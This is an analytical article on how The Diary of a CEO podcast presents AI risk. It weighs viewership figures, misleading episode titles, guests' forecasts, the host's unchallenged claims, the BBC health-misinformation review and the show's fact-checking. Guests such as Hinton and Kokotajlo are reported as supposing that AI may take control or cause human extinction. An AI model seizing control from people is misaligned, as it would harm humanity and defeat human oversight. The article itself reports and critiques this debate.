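The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. If people watched an average of 20% of the Hinton interview, its 9.21 million views would total about 166 million minutes. At 10%, they would total 83 million. A 20-minute video with 10 million views, watched halfway on average, would total 100 million. So the interview's total could be well above or somewhat below that video's, depending on the average percentage watched, which YouTube shows only to the channel's owner.

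The last three terms are matters of judgement. Someone trying to recruit AI researchers might value a viewer of a specialist channel more than one of Bartlett's, while someone trying to build public support for regulation might prefer Bartlett's viewer, because the specialist's viewers are more likely to agree already.

### The September 2026 news coverage

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) described a surge in public attention to AI risk. On 15 September, Brumfiel (2026) wrote in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, a report for the American public radio network NPR, that fears of AI wiping out humanity had been surging over the past week.

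Bartlett's interviews had carried similar warnings for more than three years, but it is hard to see them as the immediate cause. The latest of the show's main AI interviews, on 27 August, was with Zitron, who called the industry a bubble. A resignation also draws coverage from many newsrooms at once, while an interview usually gets a handful of articles about its most quotable lines. The earlier episodes may have made some people more willing to take Coxon seriously, but no available measure of the coverage can separate that effect from the effect of everything else people had heard about AI by then.

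### Evidence of influence

A survey of where people first heard about AI risk would help to settle how much the show matters, but the available polls only measure what people think about it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. An earlier survey, conducted by the research group Rethink Priorities in 2023, found that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI risks, although 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people.

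The ranking of concerns resembles the press coverage of Gawdat and Yampolskiy, in which jobs came first, but editors may choose stories about jobs because readers already worry about them. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the growth of AI videos. The Inquirer describes a surge of discontent with AI companies that gave safety campaigners a new opportunity, so public opinion may have brought viewers to the videos as well as being shaped by them.

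People on both sides of the political argument think such media matter. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, says there is a "massive awareness gap" and that the public gets much of its information from online creators. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, now runs a political fundraising group on AI. He blames what he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about the technology. Both have an interest in making the campaign look important, Miotti because he runs part of it and Sacks because he is fighting it. Neither was talking specifically about Bartlett's show.

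Bartlett says the moments he remembers most are when someone tells him the podcast made a difference to their life. He was speaking of the show as a whole, and people who weren't moved by an episode have little reason to tell him.

More direct evidence comes from a small experiment by Wilson, an advocate of public outreach on AI risk. He had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk and then asked how it had affected them. Reading took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who were much more concerned, and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. A story about people gradually losing control of AI raised concern the most, but the differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance.

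The result suggests that many people are open to these arguments when they first meet them, but it's weak evidence of lasting persuasion. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, and the experiment had no control group that read about something else. Participants also judged the change in their own views immediately after reading, when they could easily guess the answer he hoped for. Reading a short text at a researcher's request is very different from choosing a two-hour interview, or from hearing part of one while cooking.

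YouTube's figures are limited evidence of influence because they measure only exposure. A channel can see how long people watched, but not whether they understood the argument, believed it or acted on it. The Hinton interview had 208,303 likes by August 2025, about one for every 44 views, but a like could mean agreement with Hinton, admiration for him or enjoyment of the conversation.

No known study isolates the effect of *The Diary of a CEO* on people's beliefs about AI. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to watch either the Hinton interview or an episode of similar length on another subject. Several weeks later, both groups would answer questions about AI mixed in with questions on other topics.

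## How the claims were tested

In his June 2023 interview with Mo Gawdat, Bartlett said he was going to be an idiot so that listeners who knew nothing about AI could follow. This is a good way to get a clear explanation, but a host who plays the beginner will find it hard to notice when an expert exaggerates.

### The interviewing

Bartlett pressed his guests most effectively when he could raise a familiar objection. In The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), Hinton said AI would replace everybody who does routine mental work. Bartlett answered that people expect new jobs to appear. When Hinton rejected that, Bartlett raised another common argument, that a person using AI will take your job, not the AI itself. Hinton agreed. While explaining what this would mean, he made his exception for healthcare, so Bartlett's two follow-ups had narrowed the claim from "everybody" to most jobs.

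Bartlett instead challenged Gawdat for understating what AI could do. Gawdat said that ChatGPT repeated the best of what people had written and could not yet produce anything new. Bartlett replied that he had asked ChatGPT for paradoxical but true sayings that nobody had said before, then searched online and found no earlier versions. Gawdat conceded at once and said that human ingenuity was itself an algorithm. Bartlett's search was a weak test of originality, and the challenge left listeners with a bigger claim about AI than Gawdat had started with.

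Bartlett left other claims unchallenged. Hinton said cyberattacks had increased by a factor of 12, or 1,200%, between 2023 and 2024, probably because chatbots make phishing easier. (A twelvefold increase is 1,100%.) He named no source and didn't say whether he was counting attempts, successful break-ins or fraudulent emails. Bartlett asked him to explain phishing, and later spoke of an "explosion" of attacks as though the figure were settled.

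Gawdat told The Diary Of A CEO that ChatGPT had an IQ of 155 and that GPT-4 was ten times smarter than its predecessor. He said another improvement of that size would mean an IQ of 1,600, perhaps within months. IQ scores can't be multiplied this way, because someone who scores 160 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 80. Test designers set the average at 100 and usually make 15 points one standard deviation, so 1,600 would be 100 standard deviations above average, far beyond anything a test could measure. Bartlett did not challenge the figure. He soon added that ChatGPT-4 knew more than any human on the planet, and Gawdat said it knew a thousand times more.

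The most important omission was in the Hinton interview, where Bartlett didn't ask why a superintelligence would want to get rid of people, the weakest step in Hinton's argument. He asked how it might do so and suggested a method of his own, a false warning of a nuclear attack. He also said that many people think they could just turn AI off. Hinton replied by explaining how digital copies share what they learn, and Bartlett didn't raise the point again.

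Bartlett also accused the head of one of the biggest AI companies of "lying publicly". He told Hinton that a billionaire friend had described the executive's private views over lunch in London. According to the friend, the executive expected a dystopia in which people no longer worked and had huge amounts of free time, and didn't care about the harm. Bartlett said he had then watched the executive's interviews and concluded that he was lying. Hinton wondered aloud which of three people it was, and Bartlett confirmed that it was one of them.

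The story is hearsay, and Bartlett heard it from someone with no stated reason to be neutral. It also reveals less than it seems to, because Bartlett said later in the same conversation that he had heard Sam Altman and many other chief executives predict mass joblessness. If they say so in public, the only secret left is the executive's alleged indifference, which is the hardest part to check. Still, Bartlett said the story had haunted him and was part of the reason he discusses AI so often on the show.

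### Titles and probabilities

FlightStory often packages episodes with more definite claims than the guests make. The title of The Diary Of A CEO's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026), gives AI a 70% chance of "going horribly wrong", and the first line of the show notes gives a 70% chance that it leads to human extinction. A few lines further down, the notes put the odds of catastrophe "as high as 70%", which sounds more like an upper limit than a best guess.

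These are different forecasts. A future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their governments to machines would count as horribly wrong, and probably as a catastrophe, but not as extinction. In 2024, Kokotajlo had already told *The New York Times* that he put the chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. The title is close to that estimate, but the first line of the notes is a much stronger claim because it assigns the whole 70% to extinction.

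Hinton's estimate changed in a similar way. In the interview he put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%, based on a gut feeling. He described Yann LeCun, a fellow AI pioneer, as confident that people will stay in control, and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as certain that AI will kill everyone. He thought both positions were extreme and said he didn't know where between them the answer lay. The notes to his episode gave only the 20% figure and presented it as a finding.

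The title of the Hinton episode misrepresents the interview. It has Hinton saying that he tried to warn people but "We've Already Lost Control!" In the interview, he said he had been slow to see the danger, recognising it only a few years earlier, and that there was still a chance of building AI that wouldn't want to take over. He said he left Google mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire, although he timed his departure so that he could speak freely at a conference. He also said Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety.

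### Forecasts with dates

Gawdat's 2023 forecasts are old enough to check, but some are too vague to be proved wrong. He said on The Diary Of A CEO that AI would reshape the world in unprecedented ways in 2025 and 2026, not 2040. Almost any large change would fulfil that forecast. More specifically, he said that the next version of ChatGPT could be a few months away. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years later.

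His predictions about what the systems would be able to do were more accurate. He expected them to come up "very soon" with things that people had never discovered, and by late 2026 AI had solved famous mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. He put the immediate risks, mainly harm people would do with AI, three or four years away, a window that runs from June 2026 to June 2027.

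In June 2026 he made a much bolder claim, that 30% of jobs will disappear by 2027. Unemployment in the United States peaked at about 25% in the Great Depression. If he meant by the start of 2027, he is almost certainly wrong, because no large economy had lost close to 30% of its jobs by early December 2026. It is too early to judge the claim if he meant the end of that year. A fair test would have to count net losses, since employers cut and create jobs all the time, and separate the effect of AI from that of an ordinary recession.

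The Diary Of A CEO's interview with Yoshua Bengio, *Creator of AI* (2025), includes the prediction "These Jobs Won't Exist in 24 Months!" in its title. The deadline is December 2027, but the title doesn't name the jobs. A chief executive told Bartlett he would be down to 3,000 employees by the end of summer 2025. That forecast has a number and a date, but it can't be checked because Bartlett never named the company.

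### The BBC investigation and the show's replies

The most systematic check of the show's claims concerned medicine. The BBC's 2024 article *Steven Bartlett sharing harmful health misinformation in Diary of CEO podcast* reviewed the 23 health episodes released between April and November that year. Reporters identified 15 with potentially harmful claims and checked them with four experts: a cancer researcher, a specialist in public confidence in healthcare, an NHS diabetes adviser and a surgeon. A claim counted as harmful if following it as advice could damage someone's health. The 15 episodes averaged 14 such claims each.

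The average of 14 harmful claims per episode covers only the 15 episodes, out of 23, that the BBC chose because they looked problematic. That makes about 210 claims in total, so if the other eight episodes had none, the average across all 23 would be about nine. The London Economic overstated the result by reporting that the BBC had analysed more than 20 episodes and found an average of 14 in each.

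The cancer researcher Thomas Seyfried, who promotes a ketogenic diet as a treatment, said on the show that radiotherapy and chemotherapy extend patients' lives by only one or two months. Bartlett didn't react. The BBC pointed out that cancer survival in the UK had doubled over 50 years. After Aseem Malhotra, a doctor, called the Covid vaccine a net negative for society, Bartlett defended airing the view by saying that the truth is usually somewhere in the middle. That assumption is often wrong, and it leads a host to give false claims partial credit.

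The BBC did not examine any AI episodes, so its figures don't measure their accuracy. Seyfried's claims went unchallenged, as did Hinton's cyberattack figure and Gawdat's IQ figure of 1,600. But doctors can check a claim about chemotherapy against decades of patient records, while no records exist of what superintelligent machines do, and scientists as eminent as Hinton and LeCun disagree about the danger. A fact-checker could therefore correct an AI guest's statistics but could not settle the central forecast.

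Flight Studio, Bartlett's podcast production company, defended the show as an open-minded, long-form conversation. It said it researched guests thoroughly and argued that progress comes from hearing a range of voices, including ones the team disagrees with. It also complained to The Independent that the BBC had reviewed less than 4% of nearly 400 episodes. That percentage is correct but irrelevant, because the BBC had looked at every health episode over eight months and made no claim about episodes on other subjects.

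The show later introduced fact-checking, and its descriptions of the process don't agree. In December 2025 the trade publication BusinessCloud described a medical PhD graduate who reviewed health episodes. By July 2026, *The Diary Of A CEO Becomes The World's First Major Podcast* (2026), on Steven Bartlett's website, claimed that an independent medical PhD had checked every episode before publication since early 2025. In October, Sataua reports, Bartlett told *Fortune* that his team had hired the PhD for health episodes and that an independent review team now checks all of them.

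*How The Diary Of A CEO Fact-Checks Its Episodes On Screen*, on Steven Bartlett's website, gives the latest account of the process. According to the page, the PhD researcher checks some episodes, an outside company checks others, and every new episode also goes through an AI-assisted review. The page also quotes the show's executive producer, Hans Sahni, who told Business Insider that the researcher had checked 71 episodes. The show released 87 episodes in the first ten months of 2026 alone, so the July claim cannot be right.

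For the AI interviews, who does the checking matters more than how many episodes they check. Someone with a medical PhD has no special ability to judge a forecast about superintelligence, and Bartlett has not said whether the outside company employs anyone who has. The AI-assisted review uses Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Consensus, a search tool for scientific papers. When a guest criticises the AI companies, the criticism is therefore checked partly with products made by two of them. There is no evidence that this has distorted a result, but it is an odd choice for an independent check.

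The show corrects video and audio differently. In the video, short on-screen notes called "DOAC Community Notes" appear when a guest raises a disputed subject. For the audio release, the team removes statements it considers false, according to Steven Bartlett's website. Audio listeners may therefore never learn that a guest said something false, though knowing this would help them decide how far to trust the guest's other claims.

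### Criticism from two directions

Some critics think this kind of coverage frightens people for profit. UnHerd (2024) mocked the formula of the show's YouTube thumbnails, in which a pensive Bartlett and an authoritative-looking guest appear with an attention-grabbing line. The article was about health, but the description fits the AI episodes just as well. Cécile Simmons, who researches disinformation at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, told the BBC that health content with scary titles does very well because algorithms amplify it. On the show itself, Scott Galloway described predictions of a job collapse as marketing.

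Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and thinks AI could well cause human extinction, criticised the show's discussion with the evolutionary biologist Bret Weinstein for letting weak reasoning about extinction pass. He thinks the danger is real and that listeners should have heard a better argument for it.

Both criticisms can be right, because one is mainly about titles and the other about questions. A frightening title attracts viewers, and a host who doesn't test the reasoning leaves them afraid but with little idea of how strong the case is. A tougher interview might persuade more sceptics if the argument held up. The Hinton interview would have been more convincing if Bartlett had made Hinton explain why a machine would want to take over, or admit that he didn't know.

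Galloway and Ed Zitron provide some balance, but only by doubting the industry's business claims. None of the show's main AI interviews is with a computer scientist who accepts that AI will become very powerful but thinks people will keep control of it. LeCun would be the obvious choice, but listeners heard his view only in Hinton's two-sentence summary. Because the guests are interviewed separately, Hinton and Zitron never have to answer each other.

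### Bartlett's views and interests

Bartlett told Hinton that he had watched an AI agent order drinks to his studio, choosing them, adding a tip and entering his card details, and that he had built software just by describing what he wanted. He called it "amazing and terrifying at the same time". Scammers have also misused AI to copy his voice and mannerisms in Instagram and Facebook adverts for a cryptocurrency fraud, and people who had lost money wrote to him.

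Bartlett often speaks about policy as an entrepreneur. He worried that European rules put businesses there at a disadvantage, and suggested that countries which "kneecap themselves with regulation" would lose founders and investors. Hinton objected to the word "kneecap". Bartlett also told Hinton that he himself had a bias in one direction about how things will turn out, but didn't say which, and went on to talk about the dinosaurs.

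Bartlett's business has several links to AI. HeyGen, which sells AI video tools, was one of three sponsors of the Kokotajlo episode, which included a warning that AI might kill everyone. FlightStory uses AI voices to dub the show, and Bartlett is planning an AI children's show. He also runs an investment fund, which would give him another interest in AI if it holds stakes in AI companies.

A company selling AI tools presumably wants viewers to feel comfortable with AI, while a channel that depends on views benefits from an alarming title. Sponsorship didn't keep extinction out of the Kokotajlo episode. It could still have influenced which guests Bartlett invited or which questions he left out, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. Critics of the health episodes had somewhat more evidence. The BBC noted that Bartlett had invested in Huel and the nutrition company Zoe, and that founders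 of both had been guests. Simmons argued that these investments gave Bartlett a further reason to focus on health and could influence his choice of guests, but the BBC offered no proof that they had.
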